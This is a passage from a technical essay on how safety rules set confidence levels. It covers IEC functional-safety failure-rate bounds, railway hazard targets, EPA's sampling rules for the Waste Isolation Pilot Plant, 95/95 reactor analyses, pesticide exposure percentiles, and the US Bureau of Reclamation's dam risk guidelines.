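| 2 failures in 10 million hours | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 10 failures in 50 million hours | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 failures in 500 million hours | 2.1 | 2.3 |

A company that collects more data can therefore use a lower failure rate.

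For an analyst who initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, the 70% rule is only slightly stricter than a test on the mean. After the analyst updates on the two failures, the resulting distribution for the failure rate has a mean of 3.0 per 10 million hours and a 70th percentile of 3.6, which is exactly the 70% confidence bound.

### What each percentage applies to

Some of IEC's percentages apply to the failure rate of one device, and others apply to the calculated result for a whole safety function:

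| Rule | Percentage | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, failure data | At least 70% | Each failure rate | Required |
| IEC 61508, Route 2H | More than 90% | Result for the safety function | Required |
| IEC 61508, Route 2H | 90% interval | Each failure rate | Example |
| IEC 61508, proven in use | At least a 90% interval | Failure data from past use | Required |
| IEC 61511, redundancy clause | At least 70% | Reliability data | Required, unless the company uses IEC 61508's redundancy rules |
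| IEC 61511, calculation clause | 70%, or for example 90% | Each input, or the result | Suggested methods |

Kenexis, a safety consultancy, describes the 70% limit as single-sided, meaning that the engineer is 70% confident that the failure rate is below the stated figure but makes no claim about how far below.

Route 2H is an option in IEC 61508 that relaxes some redundancy requirements. The passage quoted in exida's *Back to the Basics 19 Route 2H* requires engineers to estimate the average and uncertainty of each failure rate, and gives a 90% confidence interval only as an example of how to express that uncertainty. Engineers must then carry the uncertainty through the calculation and improve the system until they are more than 90% confident that the safety function meets its target.

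In IEC 61511, the 70% requirement is in the clause on redundancy, but companies can follow the redundancy rules of IEC 61508 instead. They must still account for uncertainty in their data when they calculate the failure probability, but the percentages for that step are only in a note. According to the note, engineers can use the 70% bound for every input, or they can run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the inputs at random many times, and choose a cautious value from the results, such as one that gives 90% confidence. The two methods can give different answers for the same system, partly because the caution in each input compounds.

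The proven-in-use rule applies to manufacturers who rely on a device's record to show that it is suitable. The 61508 Association interprets the rule's 90% interval as two-sided, with a 5% chance that the device is worse than the upper end, so the upper end is a 95% bound. For two failures in 10 million hours, that bound is 6.3 failures per 10 million hours, compared with 5.3 for a one-sided 90% bound. A rule that specifies "90% confidence" therefore also has to specify whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided.

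### Less redundancy in return for better data

The choice of bound can change a valve's SIL. If mechanics test the valve once a year, the average chance that it has failed unnoticed is its failure rate multiplied by half the 8,760 hours between tests. The estimate of 2.0 failures per 10 million hours gives a probability of 0.9 in 1,000, which is in the SIL 3 range. The 70% bound gives 1.6 in 1,000 and the 90% bound 2.3 in 1,000, both in the SIL 2 range. Testing every six months would bring the 70% figure down to 0.8 in 1,000, back in the SIL 3 range.

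Even then, the plant generally couldn't rely on this valve alone for a SIL 3 function, because IEC also requires minimum redundancy. Lundteigen explains this as a limit on how far engineers trust their calculations. An optimistic failure rate could otherwise justify a design that is too simple. The FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures similarly protects against estimates that turn out to be wrong.

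Under the older method, Route 1H, the minimum redundancy depends on the safe failure fraction, roughly the share of a device's failures that either put the system in a safe state or are detected in time. According to exida, a certification company, some manufacturers inflated this fraction by adding parts whose failures had no effect on safety. IEC excluded such failures from the fraction in its 2010 revision, which also introduced Route 2H.

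Route 2H drops the safe failure fraction and sets a fixed minimum redundancy for each SIL. In exchange, the failure data must come from equipment in similar use, and the 90% confidence requirement applies. Lundteigen gives the example of a SIL 2 function that uses a complex pressure sensor with a safe failure fraction of 85%. Under Route 1H the plant needs two of these sensors, but under Route 2H it can use one. The stricter confidence level may raise the calculated failure probability so much that the plant needs the second sensor anyway, or has to test the first more often.

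This is a reasonable exchange, because redundancy partly protects against errors in the failure rates, and a company with plenty of relevant data needs less of that protection. But there is no agreed standard for how much data is enough. Lundteigen cites a suggestion from exida of 30 million hours across at least ten applications, which 1,000 devices would take about 3.4 years to accumulate. Manufacturers also depend on their customers to report failures, and a hardware or software upgrade can make earlier data irrelevant.

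### Errors in the failure record

Kenexis argues that the 70% limit already provides the necessary margin, and that further uncertainty analysis is "unnecessary and counter-productive". This is a fair objection to adding one margin on top of another, but the chi-square calculation accounts only for the small number of failures. It assumes that the record is complete and comes from similar conditions.

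If customers reported only half of the valve failures, the true count would be four. The estimate would be 4.0 per 10 million hours, above the 70% bound of 3.6 that the manufacturer calculated from two failures. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020) warns that manufacturers often receive no failure reports from users, and often claim failure rates significantly lower than those in industry databases.

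The 61508 Association notes that environmental stress can also commonly raise or lower a failure rate from the norm by a factor of up to three. A valve with a normal rate of 2.0 could reach 6.0 at a harsh site, which is above even the 90% bound. For this reason, IEC requires data from similar devices in a similar environment, but acknowledges that engineers often lack such data.

Exida conflates these problems when it explains the 90% requirement as meaning a high-quality system for collecting data. Good data collection is essential, but it is a separate requirement, since a company can correctly calculate a 90% bound from bad data.

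### Failure-free hours and the limits of testing

If there have been no failures, the Poisson equation reduces to e^(−λT) = 1 − C, so

upper bound = −ln(1 − C) / T.

If a device runs for T hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/T. This agrees with the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's figure of about three million hours to show that a failure rate is below one in a million per hour. The association also says that 100,000 hours, a common guideline for relying on a device's past use, is far too short to demonstrate a low failure rate. With no failures in 100,000 hours, the 95% bound is 3 in 100,000 per hour, three times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows.

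For a target of one in a billion per hour, the formula gives these results:

| Confidence | Failure-free hours needed | Years for a single system |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 billion | 137,000 |
| 90% | 2.3 billion | 263,000 |
| 95% | 3.0 billion | 342,000 |

Running ten thousand systems continuously for about 26 years could give 90% confidence that the design meets the target, provided that none of them failed and nobody changed the design. If the system were much worse than the target, people would probably have died by then. Testing is far more practical for modest targets. For example, 2,300 successful tests give 90% confidence that a function fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts, as long as the tests resemble real use.

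Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers cannot easily get around this limit for software. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered an analyst who starts with almost no knowledge of a program's failure rate. After the program has run for T hours without failing, the analyst should give it only about an even chance of running for another T hours without failing. If the analyst initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, the chance of surviving t more hours is T/(T + t), which is one half when t equals T. Analysts could add other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, but Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody knew its effect on failure rates well enough to support a claim of ultrahigh dependability.

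In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could reduce testing by having separate teams write several versions of a program, testing each version to a modest level, and multiplying the failure probabilities. But showing that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as the original claim. In an earlier experiment, Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of one program and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

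### Railway hazard rates

Railway engineers nevertheless use targets as strict as one in a billion per hour. Many signalling functions are SIL 4, according to Lundteigen, although some other industries consider that level unrealistic. In Europe, engineers follow EN 50126 for the overall safety process and EN 50129 for safety-related electronic systems. They set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest hourly rate allowed for a particular hazard, such as a signal showing green when the track ahead is occupied. They divide this rate among the functions that could cause the hazard. A function has to meet SIL 4 if its share is between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million per hour, the same range as in IEC 61508.

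The EU's common safety method for risk assessment, a 2013 regulation amended in 2015, sets design targets for technical systems. A failure that could lead directly to an accident affecting a large number of people and causing multiple deaths may occur no more than once in a billion operating hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours if the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one. A company that meets the relevant target and the regulation's other conditions does not have to reduce that risk further.

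The regulation specifies no confidence level for these targets, and EN 50126 and EN 50129 specify no general one for tolerable hazard rates. A company could therefore compare either a central estimate or a 90% bound with the same target. The choice matters less than it might seem, because a rate of one in a billion is too low to show by counting failures of the complete system. Engineers instead calculate it from component failure rates, as they do for aircraft.

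That calculation covers only random hardware failures. Under EN 50129, the tolerable hazard rate is a target for all failures, including those caused by design errors, but engineers have to assess these using qualitative evidence and judgement. The EU regulation similarly requires companies to control design errors through safety and quality processes appropriate to the target.

### Design faults

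A confidence bound on random hardware failures does not show whether the design is correct. If a programmer entered the wrong pressure limit, every copy of the controller would respond too late, however reliable its components were. The IEC calls such faults systematic. They can also come from a bad specification, poor installation or incorrect maintenance.

IEC requires measures to prevent and find systematic faults, much as development assurance does in aviation. It does not ask engineers to calculate a probability for these faults. Lundteigen describes tables that grade each technique from mandatory to not recommended, depending on the SIL. Companies must also arrange independent reviews, control changes to software and train their staff. For a SIL 2 function, a plant may use a general-purpose industrial controller with a good safety record only if, among other things, the controller does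 not use artificial intelligence.

These measures are supposed to make the effect of systematic faults negligible compared with the target, but there is evidence that they often don't. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association cites a review in which the research institute SINTEF examined about 12,000 maintenance reports and found that systematic failures tend to occur much more often than designers predict. A calculation that leaves out these failures can be far too optimistic, even if it uses a 90% confidence bound for every component.

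One remedy is to include systematic failures in the calculation. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010) presents a method that does this, partly as a way to overcome weaknesses in the IEC standards. The Norwegian petroleum industry uses the method widely. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association also recommends keeping systematic failures in the field data, so that the calculated figure resembles what operators will experience.

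The division between random and systematic failures is not clear-cut. The 61508 Association observes that when engineers examine a failed component, they usually find a systematic cause. Treating failures as random works because the model fits large numbers of them. This supports counting every failure, whatever its cause, but the count still can't include a design fault that hasn't yet caused a failure. Hauge and colleagues accept that their results are not the true failure probability, and recommend using them to compare designs and track performance over time.

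### Small doubts and conservative Bayesian inference

Researchers at City University London have tried to measure confidence in the whole claim, including the assumptions behind it. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue that a proper risk assessment must quantify this confidence, because a safety argument can rest on a false assumption or weak evidence.

A small doubt can matter more than the claim itself. Suppose that an analyst is 99% confident that a safety function fails no more than once in 10,000 times. The remaining 1% of belief could be anywhere above that figure, and in the worst case the function would always fail. If x is the doubt and y is the claimed limit, the chance of failure the next time the function is needed could be as high as

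x + (1 − x) × y = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 1 in 99.

The doubt contributes about a hundred times as much to this figure as the claim does. To be sure that the overall chance of failure is no more than 1 in 1,000, the analyst would need 99.91% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 claim.

This worst case exposes a weakness in any rule that specifies only a confidence level, although it is extreme and a few successful tests would rule it out. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that a system's failure rate is 1 in a billion per hour, and sees a 5% chance that a design fault makes it 1 in 100,000. The system meets a one-in-a-billion target with 90% confidence, yet its mean failure rate is about 500 times the target, because the mean depends on how bad the remaining 10% could be and a 90% rule does not.

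Ordinary Bayesian analysis can combine such doubts with test results, but the analyst has to start with a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which few people can honestly provide. In conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses the least favourable distribution consistent with those beliefs. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed this approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Povyakalo applied similar reasoning to the belief that a program has no faults.

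For example, suppose that the analyst gives a probability θ that a system has no dangerous design fault, and ignores hardware failures. If there is a fault, it causes failures at an unknown rate λ. After T hours without a failure, the mean failure rate is

(1 − θ) × λ × e^(−λT) / [θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−λT)].

A fault with a very high λ would almost certainly have caused a failure already, and one with a very low λ would rarely cause any. The mean failure rate is therefore highest at a value of λ in between, close to 1/T when θ is high. With θ at 90%, the mean failure rate cannot exceed about 0.039/T, whatever λ is.

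The table shows how much failure-free operation is then necessary to bring the mean down to one in a billion per hour:

| Initial belief that there is no dangerous design fault | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 280 million |
| 90% | 39 million |
| 99% | 3.7 million |

An analyst who initially assumed that all failure rates were equally likely would need a billion hours. Strong evidence that the design is correct, perhaps from a mathematical proof or exhaustive analysis, can replace a lot of testing. A fleet of 1,000 systems could accumulate 3.7 million hours in about five months.

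The initial belief is hard to justify. Raising it from 90% to 99% reduces the testing by a factor of ten, but engineers have no large record of similar systems, known to be free of faults, to support either figure. A single failure caused by the design would reduce the belief to zero, and the engineers would have to fix the fault and assess the new version afresh. If the analyst is unwilling to give any probability that the design is free of faults, and has no other initial beliefs, the method provides no upper limit on the mean failure rate, however long the system has run.

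## Rules that write the confidence level into law

US law applies a confidence level to computer simulations of the next 10,000 years for one nuclear waste repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. Functional safety standards, by contrast, apply theirs to failure records from real devices. At the plant, the Department of Energy buries debris from nuclear weapons work in salt beds about 655 metres underground. The debris contains plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the rules for the site, first certified it in 1998, and periodically decides whether it still complies.

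The Code of Federal Regulations' *Containment requirements* (2006) require that the chance of the total release over 10,000 years exceeding a set release limit be less than 1 in 10, and the chance of it exceeding ten times that limit be less than 1 in 1,000. For plutonium, the limit is 100 curies per million curies of long-lived heavy elements in the repository. The department expected to bury 3.44 million curies, so the limit for plutonium alone was 344 curies. If several elements escape, analysts divide each release by that element's limit and add the fractions, and a total of 1 counts as one release limit.

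The same regulation requires only a "reasonable expectation" of compliance, because proof over such a long period "is not to be had in the ordinary sense".

### A curve for each possible repository

The applicant must present its results as complementary cumulative distribution functions, which are curves that show the probability that the actual release will exceed any given size. A curve might show a 5% chance of exceeding a tenth of the release limit and a 0.3% chance of exceeding the whole limit. Analysts can read the curve at the two release sizes that the law regulates.

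EPA's *CARD 34 Results of Performance Assessments* (1998) describes how the department calculated the curves. For each one, a computer simulated 10,000 futures in which people drill into the ground at random times and places. Some boreholes hit waste and bring it to the surface, and some also hit pressurised brine below the repository. The program added up the releases in each future. If 30 of the 10,000 futures exceeded the release limit, the curve would show a probability of 0.3% at that limit.

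A single curve therefore describes aleatory uncertainty. But its position depends on physical properties that nobody knows exactly, such as how easily fluid can pass through the sealed shafts. The department assigned probability distributions to 57 of these properties. Each set of values describes a different possible repository and produces a different curve, so the spread of the curves represents epistemic uncertainty.

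EPA compares the mean of the family of curves with the limits. At each release size, analysts average the probabilities from all the curves. Suppose 99 curves give a 2% chance of exceeding the release limit and one gives 50%. The mean is about 2.5%, well below the permitted 10%, even though one of the possible repositories has five times the permitted chance.

### Why the department ran 300 curves

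The Code of Federal Regulations' *Results of performance assessments* (2006) sets a minimum sample size indirectly, by requiring that the highest curve in the sample exceed the 99th percentile of all possible curves with a probability of at least 0.95 at both regulated release sizes. The highest curve does not have to meet the release limits. The aim is to make the applicant run enough cases to include an extreme one, and the applicant must display them all.

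A curve drawn at random has a 99% chance of falling below the 99th percentile at a given release size. If the draws are independent, the chance that all n curves fall below it is 0.99ⁿ. The rule requires this to be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07.

The minimum is therefore 299 curves. The department and EPA both gave 298, which is one too few, but the error did not matter because the department ran 300.

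The draws were not quite independent, because the department generated its three sets of 100 curves with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each property's distribution into 100 equally likely slices and samples each slice once. EPA's *Technical Support Document for Section 194.55* (1998) argues that this method covers the range better than simple random sampling, so the probability should still exceed 0.95. That would certainly be true if a single property determined the release and higher values always made it worse, because every set would include a value from the top 1%. With 57 interacting properties, the argument is plausible but unproven.

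### Confidence in the mean

The rule also requires 95% statistical confidence that the mean of all possible curves meets the release limits. The department calculated this from the differences between its three sets. If s is the standard deviation of the three sets' means, then

upper confidence limit = average of the three means + 2.92 × s / √3.

The factor of 2.92 comes from the t-distribution and accounts for there being only three values. Suppose the sets give a 3%, 4% and 5% chance of exceeding the release limit. Their average is 4%, s is 1%, and the upper confidence limit is about 5.7%, so the site passes.

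This requirement is much weaker than requiring 95% of the curves to meet the limits. As analysts generate more curves, the upper confidence limit moves towards the mean, however widely the curves are spread. In the lognormal example at the start, the mean was 8 in a million and the 95th percentile was 30 in a million. The upper confidence limit on the mean would typically be about 9.9 in a million with 300 independent draws and about 8.2 with 30,000, while the 95th percentile would remain at 30.

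The Code of Federal Regulations' *Results of compliance assessments* (1996) requires 95% confidence that both the mean and the median meet the limits for radiation doses and groundwater. The median test added nothing in the original application, where EPA reports that 291 of the 300 dose estimates were zero. The median would have been zero however large the other nine were.

### Sampling error and a wrong model

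As with NASA's simulated docking manoeuvres, the 95% confidence covers only the error from running a limited number of simulations. If the model underestimates how fast brine flows, all the curves can be too low, however many simulations the department runs. A confidence bound on valve failures is at least based on how real valves performed, whereas nobody has observed the repository for 10,000 years.

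The later assessments show how much this matters. EPA reviews the site's compliance every five years, and the Department of Energy's *Results of Performance Assessments* (2014) lists the results up to that year. The table shows the releases that have a 1 in 10 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded, based on the mean curve, with 95% confidence limits in brackets. All figures are multiples of the release limit.

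| Assessment | 1 in 10 chance of exceeding | 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 rerun | 0.124 (0.123–0.137) | 0.38 (0.28–0.44) |
| 2004 application | 0.096 (0.081–0.110) | 0.51 (0.28–0.55) |
| 2004 recalculation | 0.088 (0.085–0.091) | 0.60 (0.52–0.68) |
| 2009 application | 0.100 (0.100–0.110) | 0.72 (0.48–0.92) |
| 2009 recalculation | 0.090 (0.090–0.100) | 1.10 (0.37–1.77) |
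| 2014 application | 0.037 (0.035–0.038) | 0.26 (0.11–0.38) |
| Legal maximum | 1 | 10 |

In the middle column, every later interval lies entirely below the one from 1997, and the 2014 figure is less than a third of that from 1997. The figures changed partly because the waste and the plans for the repository changed, but also because analysts revised their assumptions and corrected errors. The confidence limits were never meant to cover such changes, so a reader who took them for the full uncertainty would have been far too confident.

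### What the percentage settled in review

The sample-size rule and the requirement to display every curve made the calculation easy to check. In 2004, reviewers found that the department had used the wrong input files for two of its three sets, so some inputs were repeated instead of being drawn afresh. The department had also run only 50 cases of one program instead of 100 for each set. Both errors undermined the confidence calculation, and EPA made the department correct them and rerun the assessment.

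In the 2009 recalculation, one curve out of 300 exceeded the legal limit. The department traced it to two programs that used inconsistent volumes of brine, which exaggerated the release. EPA concluded that the curve did not affect compliance because the legal test uses the mean. That curve is probably why the mean release at the 1 in 1,000 level, 1.10, was above the 90th percentile of 1.00. If the rule had required every curve to pass, the department would have had to fix the error before EPA could recertify the site.

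A written percentage also helps in a legal dispute. A judge can check whether an applicant ran at least 299 simulations without understanding salt geology. A judge would find it much harder to decide whether a range of values for brine flow is reasonable, and American courts usually defer to agencies on such technical questions.

The choice of confidence percentage has never come close to affecting the outcome. In the original application, the highest of the 300 curves gave a 0.02% chance of exceeding the release limit, compared with the permitted 10%. At ten times the limit, all 300 curves gave a probability of zero, because a sample of 10,000 futures cannot register a probability below 1 in 10,000. EPA noted that calculating a confidence interval from such zeros could give spurious results.

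EPA reviewed the inputs more rigorously. It examined records for about 1,600 parameters, questioned 58 of them, and still had concerns about 24 after the department sent more evidence. It then ordered the 1997 rerun with its own values for those 24. The calculated releases rose slightly but stayed well within the limits.

### Assumptions fixed by rule and by experts

EPA set some of the inputs itself and left the rest to the department. In the Federal Register (1996), it said it had found no reliable way to predict future societies. Analysts must therefore assume that everything except geology, groundwater and climate stays as it is today for 10,000 years. They must set the future drilling rate equal to the surrounding region's average over the past century, and assume that drillers who hit waste keep drilling without noticing it.

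They must also assume a 1 in 100 chance per century that someone mines the minerals near the repository. That makes mining about 63% likely over 100 centuries. EPA based the 1 in 100 figure on the share of the region that people had mined in the past 100 years. As with the Dutch failure frequencies, prescribing these assumptions prevents arguments about them, though they may still be inaccurate.

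Some questions still needed judgement. The department could propose a lower drilling rate on the grounds that warning markers would deter people, but EPA thought that this reduction could not be justified for more than about 700 years. EPA saw no rigorous way to measure the markers' effect and expected the department to ask a panel of experts. Under the rule, the department may not use expert judgement in place of an experiment that it could reasonably have done. At least two-thirds of a panel must normally come from outside the department and its contractors, and the public must be able to present information to the panel.

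EPA required independent peer review of the choice of model but attached no percentage to the reviewers' verdict. The law thus sets an exact confidence level for sampling error, the easiest part of the uncertainty to reduce, and relies on "reasonable expectation" for the rest.

### Fifty-nine runs of a reactor model

Reactor engineers use a similar calculation for accidents such as a burst cooling pipe. They simulate the accident many times with different inputs and compare a result, such as the highest temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel, with a safety limit. *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2013) says the US rule requires analysts to show "with high probability" that the reactor is safe. The usual interpretation is 95/95, which means 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible results are within the limit.

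The derivation is the same as for the repository, with 0.95 in place of 0.99. The chance that n independent runs all fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95ⁿ, so

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4.

Analysts therefore need 59 runs. If the largest result is within the limit, they can claim 95/95. This is a stricter use of the largest value than at the repository, where it only shows that the sample is big enough.

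The formula doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or on the number of uncertain inputs, which makes it popular for models that take a long time to run. But the largest of 59 results varies a lot from sample to sample. Pál and Makai drew 1,000 samples of 59 values from the same lognormal distribution, whose true 95th percentile is about 28. The largest value in a sample ranged from 22 to 132. With a safety limit of 45, the same imaginary reactor would have failed on 234 of the samples and passed on the rest.

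This variation also makes it possible to cheat. A reactor whose 95th percentile is just above the limit has nearly a 5% chance of passing on any one attempt. An analyst who repeated the whole exercise 14 times and reported only the best result would have about an even chance of a pass. A 95/95 rule therefore needs a further condition, such as fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting all of them.

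More runs make the result steadier. With 93 runs, analysts can use the second-largest result instead of the largest, and with 124 they can use the third-largest. Pál and Makai (2002) derive the general formula for these numbers in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*. They also warn that testing several safety limits separately can lead to wrong decisions. If three results were independent and each had 95% confidence, the confidence that all three claims were true would be about 86%.

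Analysts usually choose the input distributions by engineering judgement. Pál and Makai point out that their own 2002 analysis covers only one part of the total uncertainty.

### A percentile over people

EPA also uses a high percentile for pesticides, but there it describes how exposure varies. EPA's *Choosing a Percentile of Acute Dietary Exposure* covers the amount of pesticide people consume in food in a single day. This amount varies because people eat different things and because some pieces of fruit carry more residue than others. When EPA simulates this variation in detail, it generally compares the 99.9th percentile of exposure with the dose it considers safe.

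If exposure at that percentile exactly equals the safe dose, one person in 1,000 exceeds it on a given day. In a population of 330 million, that is 330,000 people. The safe dose includes a safety margin, so most of them would probably come to no harm. The 99.9% describes how exposure varies across the population, not EPA's confidence in its estimate, because these people would still exceed the safe dose if EPA knew every diet and every residue perfectly.

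EPA could also be wrong about where the 99.9th percentile lies, perhaps because it has tested too few samples of a crop. To cover both kinds of uncertainty, a rule would need two percentages, such as 90% confidence that 99.9% of daily exposures are below the safe dose. The repository calculation separates the two: each curve describes chance, and the spread among the curves describes ignorance. In a 95/95 reactor analysis, the random inputs can include both normal variation in how the plant runs and ignorance of its physics. The second "95" then refers to a mixture of the two, so a reader can't tell how much of the uncertainty better research could remove.

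## Dam safety: a central estimate and a separate judgement of confidence

The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) set numeric thresholds for the risk of dam failure but, unlike the rules for the nuclear waste repository, do not set a confidence percentage. In the western states, the Bureau owns 360 dams and dikes whose failure could kill people or do serious damage. Its engineers make a central estimate of each dam's risk and compare it with the thresholds. They then judge separately whether new information could change the result.

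They measure risk in two ways. Annualized failure probability is the chance that the dam fails in a given year. Annualized life loss is the average number of deaths per year that failures would cause. To calculate it, engineers multiply the yearly probability of each type of failure by the number of people that failure would kill, then add up the results.

### The guideline line

The Bureau plots failure probability against deaths on a chart, with a guideline in three parts:

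| Deaths if the dam fails | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per year |
| 10 to 1,000 | 0.001 expected deaths per year, so 1 in 100,000 per year for 100 deaths |
| More than 1,000 | Failure probability of 1 in a million per year |

The higher a dam's risk is above the line, the stronger the justification for reducing that risk or studying it further, but the line is not a legal limit.

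The Bureau of Reclamation defends the first figure by comparing it with everyday risk. About 0.9% of Americans died in 2019, or 90 in 10,000, so a dam at the guideline of 1 in 10,000 adds little to the average person's risk. But old people account for most of those deaths. A ten-year-old's yearly risk of death is only about 1 in 10,000, and a dam at the guideline would double it if the dam's failure were certain to kill the child. However, the Bureau notes in *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a chapter of its risk analysis manual, that dam failures have typically killed a few percent or less of the people in the flooded area.

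The chapter also cites two studies of American dams, which found overall failure rates of 1.4 and 2.6 in 10,000 per year. The guideline is therefore not far below the historical rate. If each of the Bureau's 360 dams had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, one would fail about every 28 years. Failure records can show whether such a rate is plausible for dams as a group.

The flat third part makes the guideline more lenient for the dams that could kill the most people. A dam that could kill 10,000 people and has a failure probability of 1 in a million per year has an expected death toll of 0.01 per year, ten times the figure in the middle part. The Bureau reasons that reducing such small probabilities further brings diminishing returns and would take money from dams that are more likely to fail. It still expects engineers to look for practicable improvements, as under ALARP,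 and to look harder as the possible death toll rises.

### From expert judgement to a plotted point

A team of engineers first describes each way the dam could fail, which the Bureau calls a potential failure mode, and splits it into a sequence of events. Specialists estimate how often floods and earthquakes of a given size will occur. The team then estimates, mostly by judgement, how the dam would respond. For each event, they start from a probability of 50%, or from the frequency of past incidents, and adjust it for evidence that the event is more or less likely.

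Suppose that water could erode a channel through the base of an earth dam. The team multiplies the probabilities of four events, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

reservoir reaches a critical level (1/10 per year) × erosion starts (1/100) × nothing in the dam stops it (1/2) × workers fail to intervene in time (1/10) = 5 in 100,000 per year.

An earthquake could also destroy the dam, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year. To estimate deaths, the Bureau usually applies fatality rates from about 60 past floods, taking account of how severe the flood would be and how much warning people would have. None of those floods suddenly inundated a very large city. The Bureau prefers realistic estimates with wide ranges to cautious assumptions.

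| Failure mode | Probability per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal erosion | 5 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.00075 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 100,000 | 60 | 0.0006 |
| Whole dam | 6 in 100,000 | | 0.00135 |

The risk from either failure mode alone would be below the guideline of 0.001, but the dam's total risk is 35% above it. The Bureau regards a dam slightly above the guideline as practically the same as one slightly below it, because the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish them.

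The Bureau of Reclamation's *Interim Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) explicitly used a mean as the central estimate. In 2022 the Bureau mostly called it a "best estimate". It told the discussion facilitator to choose probability distributions whose means match what most of the experts think, and generally to give outlying estimates less weight.

This can remove much of the caution that a mean normally adds. Suppose four experts give an event a probability of 1% and a fifth gives it 30%. The mean is 6.8%, but the majority's figure is 1%. The facilitator may be right to discount an expert who has misread the evidence. But if the fifth expert has noticed something the others missed, the plotted point will barely reflect it.

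### Uncertainty and confidence

The Bureau of Reclamation defines uncertainty as the range within which an estimate could lie, whether because of chance or lack of knowledge. "Confidence in the portrayal of risk" concerns whether new information could change the estimate enough to affect the decision, so an estimate can be very uncertain and still deserve high confidence.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Building the Case* (2019), another chapter of the manual, gives the example of a dam 12 kilometres from an active fault. The loose soil under the dam would probably lose its strength in a strong earthquake. The estimated failure probability is 0.0035 per year. A failure could kill between 50 and 400 people, and the Bureau calculates 0.63 expected deaths per year if a failure kills 180, or 0.18 if it kills 50.

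The calculation appears to count the strongest earthquakes twice. Counting them once would lower the failure probability to about 0.0027 per year. Even with that probability and only 50 deaths, the risk would be more than 100 times the guideline. Neither the apparent double counting nor the wide range of possible deaths affects the decision, so the engineers can recommend repairs with high confidence.

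The eroding dam differs because its result depends heavily on the 50% chance that nothing stops the erosion. If soil tests showed that coarser material downstream would trap the eroding particles, the team might reduce that chance to 5%, and the total would fall to about 0.0007 expected deaths per year. Bad test results might raise the chance to 90% and the total to about 0.002. Because the tests could move the estimate across the line, confidence is low, and the Bureau would normally do the tests before paying for repairs.

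In the 2019 manual, the Bureau of Reclamation combines risk and confidence to set priorities:

| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk above the guideline | Second priority: collect data and estimate the risk again | First priority: plan repairs and consider interim measures |
| Risk below the guideline | Third priority: collect data if worthwhile | Fourth priority: no action, or cheap and sensible improvements |

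Greater uncertainty about a dam's risk makes the Bureau more likely to study the dam further, whereas under a percentile test it usually makes a facility more likely to fail the test. HSE's approach in Britain is nearly the opposite of the Bureau's. The less its analysts know about a hazard, the worse the scenario they assume. The Bureau's choice makes sense for an owner of many dams with a limited budget, because money spent rebuilding a sound dam isn't available for a dangerous one.

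People may stay in danger while engineers investigate. In 2011 the Bureau of Reclamation gave dams suspected of very high risk an urgent rating, the second of five, even when confidence was low. In 2022 it listed high confidence as a typical feature of that rating. A dam with a relatively high estimated risk but low confidence typically gets the fourth rating, for which routine monitoring may be enough. The ratings are flexible, and the Bureau can lower a reservoir during a study, but low confidence can still reduce the priority given to a dangerous dam.

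Engineers can also be confident and wrong. The Bureau's Teton Dam in Idaho failed in 1976. Its designers had dug fractured rock out of the foundation and filled the trenches with soil that water could erode. The trenches looked like a type the Bureau had used many times, so its engineers did not immediately see the danger. A team with that experience might well have reported high confidence.

### The dam safety case

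The team presents its reasoning in a dam safety case, a written argument for repairs, further study or no action. The case covers the dam's design and condition, the risk estimates, and how much confidence they deserve. With a good case, managers may leave a dam plotted above the line alone for the time being, or act on one plotted below it.

In one of the manual's examples, a dam had operated for more than 80 years without a serious leak, and its estimated risk did not justify repairs. But the ground beside the spillway wall had sunk, possibly more than once. The builders might have left a timber frame there, and the dam had no engineered filter to stop erosion. The recommendation was that repairs could become justified if an investigation found bad conditions.

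The Bureau of Reclamation's technical team has to recommend a decision and argue for it. The Bureau wants the information to be "definitive, rather than balanced". This makes the team's reasoning clear, but managers may not hear the best argument against the recommendation. An advisory team reviews recommendations before managers accept them, and the Bureau reconsiders each dam about every six years. The Bureau also warns engineers not to build a case for a decision that someone has already made.

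### Why the Bureau stopped calculating uncertainty bands

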